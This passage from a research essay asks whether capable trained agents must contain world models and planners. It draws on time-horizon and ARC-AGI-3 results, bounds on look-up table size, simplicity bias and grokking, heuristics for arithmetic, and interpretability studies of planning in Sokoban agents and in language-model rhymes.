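METR excludes the kind of length that the theorem's proof relies on. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. For the theorem, solving all of them in sequence would be a goal with a depth of at least a thousand. The throwing game gets its depth the same way, by repeating one simple action.

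Human time also doesn't measure difficulty for an AI evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Converting time into depth at a fixed rate would treat these two advances as equal.

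Even if we knew the depth of every task, a benchmark average wouldn't be a regret bound. It can hide complete failures on some tasks, and it depends on which tasks the designers chose. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real work. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Benchmarks also don't usually include the best possible policy's success rate, which we need to calculate regret. If a task depends partly on luck, an agent that succeeds half the time might have no regret.

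Nayebi's theorem accepts an average, but only over its own family of bets. An average over software tasks can't replace it.

### Reliability in unfamiliar environments

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and mostly involve software. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, places agents in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The agents have to explore, work out how the game responds to their actions, infer the goal, and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all of the games.

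ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the model's score depended heavily on the "harness", the software that connects a model to a game and determines what it can remember. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. These best scores came at different levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

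The difference shows how much reliability can depend on memory. The theorems define an agent as a rule that can use its whole history to choose an action. An agent that forgets part of its reasoning may repeat a mistake it had learned to avoid. So when we apply a theorem to a language model, we have to treat the model and its harness together as the agent. Whether a given model meets the condition can depend on its harness.

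Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's caution that the games, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic. In a deterministic environment every transition probability is 0 or 1, so P(1 − P) is zero, and so is the theorem's bound at any depth above 1. An agent with some chance of success on every goal the best policy could achieve would therefore need an exact model, even if the agent were very unreliable. Compounding errors would then matter much less than when P = 0.5.

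But the benchmark only requires a player to win each game, not to reach any state an observer might name. A player can often win without learning what the unnecessary moves do, so a score of 99.9% doesn't establish the theorem's premise. ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it is unlikely to have won by chance. The model also expressed the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning. These observations are better evidence than the score that it built world models in these games, but they come from watching how the model worked, not from applying the theorem.

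### Measuring regret by depth

To find out how closely trained agents meet the condition, researchers would need to measure regret at each goal depth on a fixed family of tasks. Richens and colleagues did this for their small agents at ten depths between 10 and 600. Researchers could do the same with language-model agents in simulated environments with known transition probabilities, which would let them calculate how often the best possible policy would succeed.

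The family of tasks should include goals like those in the proof, where only the opening choice requires judgement, and goals that require many correct actions in a row. Comparing performance on the two kinds of goal would separate agents that misjudge the odds from agents that know what to do but make mistakes along the way. Developers should not train on these tasks, and the family should stay the same across model generations.

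The researchers would need to test the agent many times on each goal. If the best policy always succeeds, the agent has to succeed 29 times in a row before we can be 95% confident that its regret on that goal is below 0.1. The researchers should then report the distribution of regret across goals at each depth, including the share of goals at which the agent always fails, instead of a single average.

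If errors are independent and equally common on every goal, the logarithm of the success rate will fall linearly with depth, and the slope will show how accurate a model the theorem can guarantee. If the curve flattens because the agent always fails at some goals and rarely fails at others, the worst-case theorem doesn't apply, even if the agent's average success rate is high. Repeating the measurement with newer models would show whether training removes the complete failures or only improves performance on goals agents can already achieve.

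## Whether learning finds compact programs or large tables

Even an agent with no regret at any depth could be a look-up table. The 2025 theorem allows this because it concerns only the information a policy carries. Altair's formalism excludes tables by discarding every policy whose description is longer than n bits. So we need to know whether anything in training or evolution limits description length in a similar way.

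### How large a table would have to be

Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* considers a closed box that takes in strings, returns strings, and seems to compute some function. No finite number of tests can prove that it does, because a table could hold all the answers. But if we know the length of the program in the box, we can rule out a table once the box has answered more questions than a table of that length could store.

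Harwood counts a program as a look-up table if it stores a representation of every input and output and searches through them for the right row. The program may compress the entries. A table for N questions has 2N entries, and if entry k appears r_k times, the best possible code gives it log₂(2N/r_k) bits. Adding these up over the distinct entries, the table takes at least

Σ r_k log₂(2N/r_k) bits.

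If no entry repeats, a table for N questions takes 2N log₂(2N) bits. A table for 512 questions would have 1,024 entries of 10 bits each, or 10,240 bits. A 10,000-bit program that answers all 512 questions correctly is therefore too short to be such a table. Unlike a table, a program that adds a thousand zeros to the end of its input stays the same length however many questions we ask it.

Tables for agents can be smaller, because the same few actions appear in many rows. If the rows are in a fixed order, the table doesn't need to store the histories either. Suppose an agent receives one of ten possible observations at each step and chooses between two actions. Its table needs only one bit per row, but 10¹² rows for 12 steps and 10²⁰ for 20. (Including the rows for earlier steps adds about a tenth.) A network with 10¹² 16-bit parameters has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. It could hold the first table, but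 it would have to be about six million times larger to hold the second.

The number of steps a table can cover depends little on the network's exact capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random data, where there is nothing to generalise, and found that the models could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter instead of 16, the longest table our network could hold would cover 12 steps instead of 13, because each extra step makes the table ten times larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens instead of ten observations, even a table for three steps would be too large.

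The size of a real network is therefore a naturally occurring limit on description length, and so is the size of a genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, at two bits each, which isn't enough to store a ten-step table in our example.

However, this argument applies only to tables that cover every possible history. If an agent only ever encounters a billion different histories, a table of those would fit easily. To rule out a table in the trillion-parameter network by Harwood's method, we might have to check more than 10¹³ answers. Testing the network on randomly chosen 20-step histories would take far fewer checks. Even if the network used every bit for its table, it could cover only about one history in six million, so it would have to guess almost every time. It would have about one chance in a million of guessing correctly 20 times in a row. This test assumes that we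 know the right action for each history tested and that the two possible actions are right about equally often.

### Rules that fit under the cap

A program can also combine a table with some calculation, as one of Harwood's readers pointed out. Harwood's example is a program that finds the last digit of a number, then looks up that digit's square in a short table, which works for whole numbers of any length. Harwood counts this as computing the function because the first step captures something important about how the function works. He agrees that ruling out tables anywhere in a program would require counting the function's different outputs instead of its inputs. An agent with two actions has only two outputs, so we would learn almost nothing from that count.

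If our agent considers only its last three observations, it needs a table of 1,000 rows, however long it runs. This table gives it an action for each of the 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps. The agent could instead use a few thousand rules of thumb, each covering a different kind of situation. Both policies would easily satisfy Altair's cap, and both could perform well in a forgiving environment.

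The cap forces a policy to use some regularity in its environment. If a network had a trillion separate rules, each would have to cover an average of 100 million of the 10²⁰ histories. But this is far from requiring a world model or a planner, and Harwood calls his result a "very weak" selection theorem. One reader argued that for predicting what a program will do, which algorithm it uses almost always matters more than whether it is a table. Harwood didn't think they substantively disagreed.

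### A bias towards simple functions

Large networks have room for a great many rules, so Wentworth's compression argument holds only if training favours short programs even when long ones would fit. The best evidence that it does comes from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025).

They studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They measured the complexity K of a function by how far a standard method could compress its list of 128 answers. A function that always answers "no" has a very low K, and one with random answers has a high K.

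The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so nearly all functions are complex. But when Mingard and colleagues chose a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting any particular function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. These effects cancel, so the network was about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one.

Even a slightly weaker bias would have a large effect. If the probability of each function fell as 2^(−0.9K), functions with a complexity of 100 would together be 512 times as likely as functions with a complexity of 10.

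Mingard and colleagues tested this by weakening the bias, which they did in one type of network by making its initial parameters more spread out. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the rest. Of the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data perfectly, most do no better than chance on the other inputs. Networks with the usual bias did much better than those with the weaker bias when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

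Another of their experiments comes close to testing Altair's cap. They discarded every function whose complexity was above some limit. Raising this limit above the complexity of the target function steadily increased the number of mistakes that a learner with no bias made on new inputs, but it made little difference for a network with the usual bias. The bias therefore has much of the effect of a cap, without anyone having to choose a value for n.

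These were small networks learning artificial functions. Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with two standard image datasets, but they couldn't do the full calculation for networks of that size. They also think much of the recent progress in large models probably comes from further biases in the training process.

A more basic limitation is that K measures the complexity of a network's behaviour, whereas Altair's cap applies to the policy's own description. A function has a low K if some short program computes it, even if the network computes it in a roundabout way, with many overlapping parts. So the bias towards simple functions is a reason to expect that a short program for the network's behaviour exists, but not that the network runs that program.

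Evolution may have a similar bias. According to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, random inputs tend to produce simple outputs in many systems, including the shapes of proteins and RNA. This affects which variations natural selection can act on. But a simple molecular shape is very different from a compact procedure for choosing actions.

### From memorising to a general method

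Grokking is the clearest case of a network replacing something like a table with an algorithm. In a typical experiment, a network is trained on a fraction of the possible sums in clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. It soon gets all its training sums right but does badly on the others, as a table would. Much later, with no new data, it begins to get the others right.

Many of these experiments use weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every training step. Varma and colleagues, in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), explain grokking as a competition between two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. Weight decay favours the circuit that needs smaller parameters to produce equally confident answers. The memorising circuit needs larger parameters with every example it stores, while the generalising circuit does not, so weight decay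 should favour the generalising circuit above some critical number of examples.

Suppose memorising takes one unit per example and the general method takes 500 units in total. With 300 examples memorising is more compact, but with 1,000 it takes twice as many units as the general method. A preference for compactness can therefore favour a table when there are few examples to store. The theory also predicts "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising if it continues to train on too few examples.

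*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) supports part of this explanation by proving that once a network with weight decay has memorised its training data, further training approximately minimises the size of its parameters while keeping its answers to the training examples correct.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured how long networks take to switch from memorizing to generalizing in 297 training runs that ended in grokking. According to its fitted formula, doubling the share of examples used for training makes the switch happen about four times as fast, doubling the weight decay about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the network's width only about 1.2 times as fast. The paper also found that weight decay determines whether grokking occurs at all, and concluded that the speed of compression matters more than the number of parameters.

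Other work disputes that weight decay is necessary. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks without it learned general methods for clock arithmetic even though their parameters kept growing. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which weight decay affects how long grokking takes and how accurate the network becomes, but not whether it occurs.

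*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) turned off weight decay in a network that had already learned a general method for a task with nested brackets, and accuracy fell by only 0.009. The paper concludes that weight decay drives compression after grokking and is "not the engine of generalization". The experiment is weak evidence for the claim about generalization, because the network had already generalised with weight decay on.

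In the same experiment, a linear formula for recovering bracket depth from the network's activity explained 99% of the variation without weight decay, but only 85% with it. The network trained with weight decay still had the depth information, so compression may make the structure inside a network harder to see.

Vendrov's objection to the compression argument was that penalising large parameters isn't the same as favouring short descriptions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) claims in its title that the two are equal. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Even if the claim is true of the smallest possible parameters, ordinary training may not find them. The paper also notes that developers usually train large networks with a newer form of weight decay, to which the classical statistical justification doesn't apply.

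Whatever its cause, grokking shows that learning can replace memorised answers with a general method. But clock arithmetic has a short, exact algorithm, unlike most of what a language model learns. Morris and colleagues report something similar in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The models memorised their training text until they reached capacity, then memorised less as they began to generalise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest could hold about 675 megabytes. Developers usually train language models on far more text than they could memorise, so this pressure to generalise occurs naturally. However, a model can get better at predicting new text by learning either many partial rules or a single general procedure.

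### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic is a good test of whether learning finds compact programs or large tables, because it has a short algorithm that children learn at school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". They found what they call a "bag of heuristics" rather than the school algorithm or a table of answers.

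Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to a pattern in the numbers. In Llama3-8B, the model studied most closely, one neuron responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range slightly more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. None of these neurons can determine the answer alone, but when the correct answer is 158, together they give it more support than any other number.

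About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each type of arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable pattern. When they disabled all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less.

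A full table for addition with answers up to 1,000 would need about 500,000 rows, so the model's 3,200 neurons are far fewer parts, though they may not take fewer bits, because each neuron has thousands of parameters. The school method needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. The model's solution is therefore somewhere between a table and an algorithm, and it doesn't generalise perfectly. When the model made mistakes, it had enough heuristics for the problem, but they gave slightly too little support to the right answer.

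Nikankin and colleagues also looked for a change like grokking in copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during training. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic came after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, and the heuristics already explained most of its performance. The heuristics then developed gradually, and no general algorithm replaced them.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce many partial rules even when a much shorter method exists. But these models treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which made the school method harder to find because it works with separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that read one digit at a time might give different results, and that it's unclear whether stronger regularisation, such as weight decay, would help. The models also had to answer immediately. Current models can write out intermediate steps,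 which lets them use a general method even if each step relies on heuristics.

### Language models as look-up tables

Cunningham (2026), in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, proposes that language models can do only tasks for which they have seen "sufficiently similar" examples in training. He argues that they have more training data than humans but are worse at generalising from it. A task's rarity should therefore predict a model's success better than it predicts a human's.

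His example compares chess with "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules. A typical human might be somewhat better at chess than at chmess, but he expects the gap to be far larger for a typical language model, because much of the model's skill comes from imitation. The comparison would be a good test because chmess can be as difficult as chess but is much rarer. The essay is an unfinished draft and gives no data for the comparison.

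The theory could also explain why models fail more often at long tasks, since these are more likely to include a step that is rare in the training data. A model would then fail the same tasks every time, which fits GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks.

It is hard to decide what counts as "sufficiently similar". If we judge similarity by whether the model succeeds, no result could contradict the theory. Cunningham also allows models to succeed at a rare task by dividing it into common ones, such as multiplying two numbers and then naming the capital of Bolivia. But a system that could divide any new task into familiar parts would have much of what Wentworth means by general-purpose search. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are hard to explain with a simple version of the theory, and if the theory allows enough decomposition to explain them, the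 model it describes is not much like a look-up table.

A more detailed version of the idea describes a language model as a huge collection of small circuits, each of which can do a short calculation. The model classifies the problem and applies the circuits that fit. When one approach fails, it switches to another but learns little from the failure. This would explain how a model could be very capable without single-mindedly pursuing a goal. This version also avoids the table-size argument, because each circuit can handle many inputs.

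Networks can fit in more circuits than we might expect by using the same neurons for many features, as long as only a few of those features are active at once. But each circuit needs parameters to define it, so a network can't have more independent operations than parameters, which limits a trillion-parameter network to about a trillion operations. The circuits would then have to be quite general to handle most of the situations the network might face, for the reason given in the table-size argument.

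The most important objection is that a collection of shallow circuits could behave very much like an agent even if no single circuit does any planning. One circuit's output can trigger the next, and a model that writes out its reasoning can repeat this thousands of times, so the planning might be in the sequence of steps. People also rely on quick, imperfect rules for most individual thoughts, yet they can combine those thoughts into a plan.

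Shallow circuits can also be general, since networks with a single layer can learn clock arithmetic. *against llm reductionism*, an earlier response to descriptions of language models as "just" massive look-up tables, cites evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and representations of the world. So we can't tell whether a model has agent structure just from finding many small circuits in it. We also need to know how the circuits work together.

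Gradient descent may be more likely than evolution to produce narrow rules. It adjusts a network to do better on particular examples, so the network can learn a rule that helps with only a few of them. Natural selection acts on an organism's whole lifetime, which gives a general ability more chances to be useful than a narrow one. But this is speculative, and most species have evolved rather narrow abilities. Brains use a lot of energy, and some lineages, such as the ancestors of mussels, have evolved simpler ones.

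### Short programs that don't plan

Even if learning finds short programs, those programs need not be agents. The left-wall rule is short too, and sorting programs are short, general and reliable but have no preferences about the world.

Short programs can also generalise badly. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut, which relies on a superficial feature of the training data. For example, a network trained to recognise cows in photographs might be detecting grass instead. "Look for grass" is a shorter rule than any description of a cow, and it works until a photograph shows a cow on a beach. A preference for short programs would favour this rule unless the training data included enough cows in other places.

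Altair suggests a different filter that could exclude such rules: requiring policies to be robust. A finite table stops working if we add environments for which it has no rows, whereas a policy with agent structure may cope with them. If we kept adding environments, we might not need a limit on description length. But a rule such as wall-following can cope with infinitely many new mazes, so the filter excludes such rules only if we add environments in which they fail.

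Description length also ignores how long a program takes to run. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, so a short program could in principle play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. A program with limited time can't do this and needs to store knowledge about which moves are worth considering, which makes it longer.

Real networks and brains have limited time as well as limited memory. A strict memory limit favours general search, which takes little space to describe, but a strict time limit favours stored rules, which give answers quickly. Altair's formalism limits only memory. A more realistic version would limit both, and the best policy might be a planner that relies heavily on stored heuristics, as Wentworth expects, or the heuristics alone if the problems are familiar enough.

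### Varying size and regularisation

To find out whether limited space or a preference for simplicity produces general structure, researchers could train networks ranging from barely large enough for the tasks to a hundred times larger, all on the same tasks. They would repeat this with several strengths of weight decay, including none. The tasks should involve reaching many different goals, since arithmetic doesn't require a plan. They would then compare only networks that perform equally well on new tasks, so that differences in performance couldn't explain differences in structure.

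*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* has already varied width and weight decay, but its formula describes when networks generalise, not how they are organised. One way to measure their organisation is to disable a component and see which tasks the network gets worse at. Disabling part of a bag of heuristics should do the most damage on problems that fit a particular pattern, whereas disabling a shared search procedure or world model should affect nearly every goal. This test would be more reliable than looking for structure with a simple linear formula, since weight decay can make a network's information harder to read.

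If general structure comes from a lack of space, it should be clearest in the smallest networks and fade as they get larger. If it comes from weight decay, it should also appear in large networks, but only those trained with weight decay. If it comes from a bias that networks already have, it should appear at every size and every strength of weight decay. If networks perform equally well across all these conditions with only collections of partial rules, learning may still favour simple behaviour, but it doesn't impose the limit on description length that would force agent structure.

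## Whether trained networks contain the predicted structure

Even if a network is compact, reliable and trained in varied environments, the theorems may reveal little about its internal structure. They imply that a capable system has a world model, but researchers use "world model" to mean at least three different things.

Suppose a warehouse robot pushes crates across a floor that is slippery in places. The robot has a *recoverable model* if an observer can use its choices between goals to work out how likely a crate is to slide. It has a *distinguishing memory* if its memory differs after histories that call for different actions. For example, if two aisles look identical but a crate blocks the far end of one, the robot might remember which aisle it has entered. It has a *working model* if some part of it represents where a crate would end up after a push, and it uses this part to compare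 routes before moving.

A robot can have one of these without the others. A look-up table of good choices contains a recoverable model but not a working one. A robot that records everything it sees has a distinguishing memory even if it never predicts anything. A robot might know exactly how crates slide but plan so badly that this knowledge can't be recovered from its choices. Richens and colleagues point out that looking at a network's activations could then uncover knowledge that their method would miss.

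The 2025 theorem and its extensions by Cifuentes and by Khetarpal and colleagues establish a recoverable model. Nayebi's theorem about memory and the similar result of Yamin and colleagues establish a distinguishing memory. None establishes a working model, which is closest to what Wentworth asked for. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, and make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. Nayebi's proof only limits how often the agent's memory can fail to distinguish two histories that call for opposite bets, although Nayebi writes that low regret forces an agent to "implement" predictive internal state, which may sound like a working model.

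### When an observer can attribute beliefs to a system

Some recent mathematical work concerns when we can say that a system models its environment at all. Suppose a machine monitors a coin under a cloth, using a sensor that is right 80% of the time. The machine contains only a counter, which starts at zero, goes up by one when the sensor reports heads and down by one when it reports tails. An observer can interpret the counter as a belief about the coin. At +1 the probability of heads is 80%, at +2 about 94%, and at +3 about 98.5%. This interpretation works because the counter changes exactly as Bayes's rule requires beliefs to change. It would fail for a counter that moved at random.

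*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) calls such a reading an "interpretation map", which assigns each internal state a probability distribution over states of the outside world. The purpose is to identify the properties a physical system must have before we can claim that it holds prior beliefs about something hidden. But the machine with the counter meets this standard without acting on its beliefs, so an interpretation map alone doesn't show that a system has a working model.

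Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, distinguish how a system works from an observer's description of it as if it had a model. Their example is the Braitenberg vehicle, a simple machine whose sensors connect directly to its motors, which can make it turn towards a light. The vehicle seems to seek the light, and an observer can use an interpretation map to attribute a model to it, but nothing inside it was built as one. Horibe and Suzuki also note that these accounts assume a successful regulator without explaining how it arises, which is what we need to know about training and evolution.

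Horibe and Suzuki give a biological example in which the link is clearly inside the system. When the temperature rises, *E. coli* suppresses its respiration genes in anticipation of a lack of oxygen. If the relationship between temperature and oxygen is reversed, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response. The response therefore carries information about the environment, and selection keeps it only while that information is correct. But a fixed link between two conditions is much less than a model that the bacterium could use to compare plans.

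*An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (2024) takes the robot's point of view instead of an observer's. It proves that if a robot's internal system satisfies a condition called sufficiency, the system's structure mirrors the environment's. The robot can check this condition using only its own sensors and internal states. This is a stronger conclusion than an interpretation map provides. However, the condition concerns the internal system and not its performance, so the result doesn't establish whether capable robots satisfy it.

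Even a clear internal model may not be a model of the environment. Suppose the machine with the coin can also toss it again, and always does so after at most three readings. Its counter then needs only seven positions, from −3 to +3. The machine would need an unlimited counter to predict what the sensor would report if nobody ever tossed the coin again. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to show that a compact model learned from an agent's own experience may describe only how that agent and its environment normally interact. The 2025 theorem concerns the results of every action in every state, including actions the agent would normally avoid. So researchers who find a model inside a network still have to check whether it covers anything beyond the network's usual behaviour.

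### Probes, interventions and circular reasoning

Researchers usually look for a model with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some feature of the world from a network's activations. The best-known early example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network received only the moves, but a probe could predict from its activations which pieces were on the board. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how much such results depend on the researchers' concepts. Probes gave very different results when the labels for each square were "black" and "white" than when the labels depended on whose turn it was.

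The probes of Othello-GPT also recovered less than the theorems cover. They found the state of the board, whereas the 2025 theorem concerns what happens after each action. A probe can establish only that a network contains information, not that the network uses it.

To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers change its activations and observe its behaviour. In the warehouse, they might alter the activations that represent a crate's position so that the crate seems to be one square further left, then check whether the robot steers as if it were there. Richens and colleagues warn that this test risks circular reasoning, because it requires the robot to behave well when researchers change its representation of the world. Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that an agent behaves well under such changes and concludes that it has a causal model. Assuming that the robot will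 respond consistently is therefore close to assuming that it has a causal model.

The warning applies when researchers assume consistency, but they can also test for it. A robot can fail the test by ignoring the change to its activations or driving into a wall, so success is evidence. The circularity is more serious for the question of whether performance forces structure. A robot that responds well to altered activations has shown a competence that ordinary performance doesn't require. If researchers examined only networks that pass this test, they would learn nothing about networks that perform equally well but fail it.

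### Planning in Sokoban

The strongest evidence for a working model comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner may be stuck forever. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned to play on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. Its training was "model-free", meaning nobody gave it a model of the game or trained it to predict what would happen next. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

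They first trained probes to predict, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter that square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes with only 160 parameters did much better than similar probes that were given the board directly, so the probes weren't computing the plan themselves.

The predictions for all the squares combined to form connected routes from boxes to targets. These plans matched the agent's later behaviour more closely when Bush and colleagues made it wait five steps before moving. The researchers also watched the agent build routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, sometimes abandoning an obvious route that was blocked. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples like these, so it is weaker than the evidence that it forms them.

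To test whether the agent acts on its plans, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never take, and to mark the first step of the long route as part of the plan. The agent had to fill in the rest. They counted the change as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route, and compared it with random changes of similar size:

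| Layer of the network | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random changes | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random changes varied widely, but the difference was large in nearly every case. The plans also appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to solve more levels when it had extra time to compute.

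Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of how a network with the same design plans. Its memory consists of 96 "channels", each of which stores a number for every square. They found that 59 of these hold the plan. In one, for example, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. When the researchers stopped these 59 channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by only 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 chosen at random from the 59.

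The network extends a plan with small grids of weights that it applies at every square. If the plan is to push a box right, these weights activate "push right" on the next square to the right, where the box would be. The weights therefore encode how each move changes a position, which is part of what Taufeeque and colleagues call a transition model. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately. They also used their understanding of the weights to make a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 board.

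This comes close to agent structure, because the network represents the results of possible moves and uses them to choose a route. It has something like a representation of what it prefers, since targets activate the routes that lead to them. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimiser", a learned system that pursues goals by its own internal reasoning. The network's preferences differ slightly from its training reward. Training penalised every step, but the plan doesn't record a route's length. The network usually prefers short routes, but only because they connect a box to a target sooner.

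However, Wentworth wanted a world model and a search process in separate modules, and in this network the same weights implement both. The network's design also made planning easier to learn, because its internal state has a position for each square and it repeats its calculations several times before every move. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

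The 2025 theorem doesn't explain these results. It assumes that the agent can always return to an earlier state, which is false in Sokoban, and that it accepts a wide range of goals. This agent always has to put boxes on targets, although the targets' positions change from level to level. The results support Wentworth's expectation better, because the levels are too varied to memorise and training produced a general procedure that solves many new levels, though not all.

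### Planning a rhyme

Rhymed verse is a convenient test of planning in language models because a poet often has to choose the last word of a line before writing the rest. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes this way. They used circuit tracing, which Friedman and Duede describe as replacing parts of a network with simpler parts that give similar outputs but have far fewer features active at a time. Researchers can then follow which features affect the next word. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such an explanation holds only for the prompt studied, whereas their analysis of the weights of a Sokoban-playing network applies to every level of the game.

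A model might also produce a rhyme without choosing it in advance. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced circuits for 100 couplets in each of several models. In the larger ones, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active partway through the second line. The model then copies features for the first line's final sound, such as "rhymes with -ayed", from the end of that line, and these eventually produce a rhyming word. This circuit could work even if the model did not represent a particular rhyming word when it began the second line.

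*Where's the Plan?* (2026) proposes definitions that separate these possibilities. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "fright" and the model ends the second with "night". If a probe can predict "night" much better from the activations at one position than from those elsewhere, that position has a "planning-compatible representation". To count as a "causally active planning site", it must also usually make the model switch to a different rhyme when researchers replace its activations with those from a couplet with that rhyme.

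*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in rhymes and in answers to questions, even in the smallest models it examined, though the evidence was weaker there. The circuits for the two tasks have a similar shape but differ in their details. Wentworth's argument for general-purpose search implies that a system reuses one procedure for many goals, so separate circuits are evidence against it, at least for these tasks. Choosing a rhyme also requires a model to anticipate only what it will write, whereas the theorems are about predicting how the world would respond to different actions.

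### Accurate predictions without Newton's laws

The best-known contrary evidence comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025). They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

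They then tested what the network had learned by training it a little further on a new task and watching how it generalised. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should quickly learn to predict the force on each planet, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that described these predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas didn't include the distance between the planet and the sun, although gravity depends on its square. The same search recovered Newton's law from a system that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

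Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. They gave networks small new tasks whose answers depended only on the position of the pieces, then checked whether the networks treated different lists of moves alike if they led to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one with no training on the game scored 0.708. The trained networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, which is what they had learned to predict.

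A simpler experiment complicates this apparently strong support for the view that a task forces only the distinctions it tests. Networks received records of moves along a line of five positions and had to predict the next move, which could be left, right or staying put. All three moves are legal at positions 2, 3 and 4, and the networks tended to treat those positions alike. But the task does test the difference between them a little later, since moving left twice is legal from position 3 but not from position 2.

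The networks must have had access to this distinction when they needed it, since their top predictions were always legal. A transformer can reread the whole list of moves at each step, so it doesn't have to keep track of its current position. The experiment is therefore consistent with Nayebi's theorem if we count the list as part of the transformer's memory. It also shows that a network can have a memory that makes such distinctions without organising it in a way that helps with new tasks.

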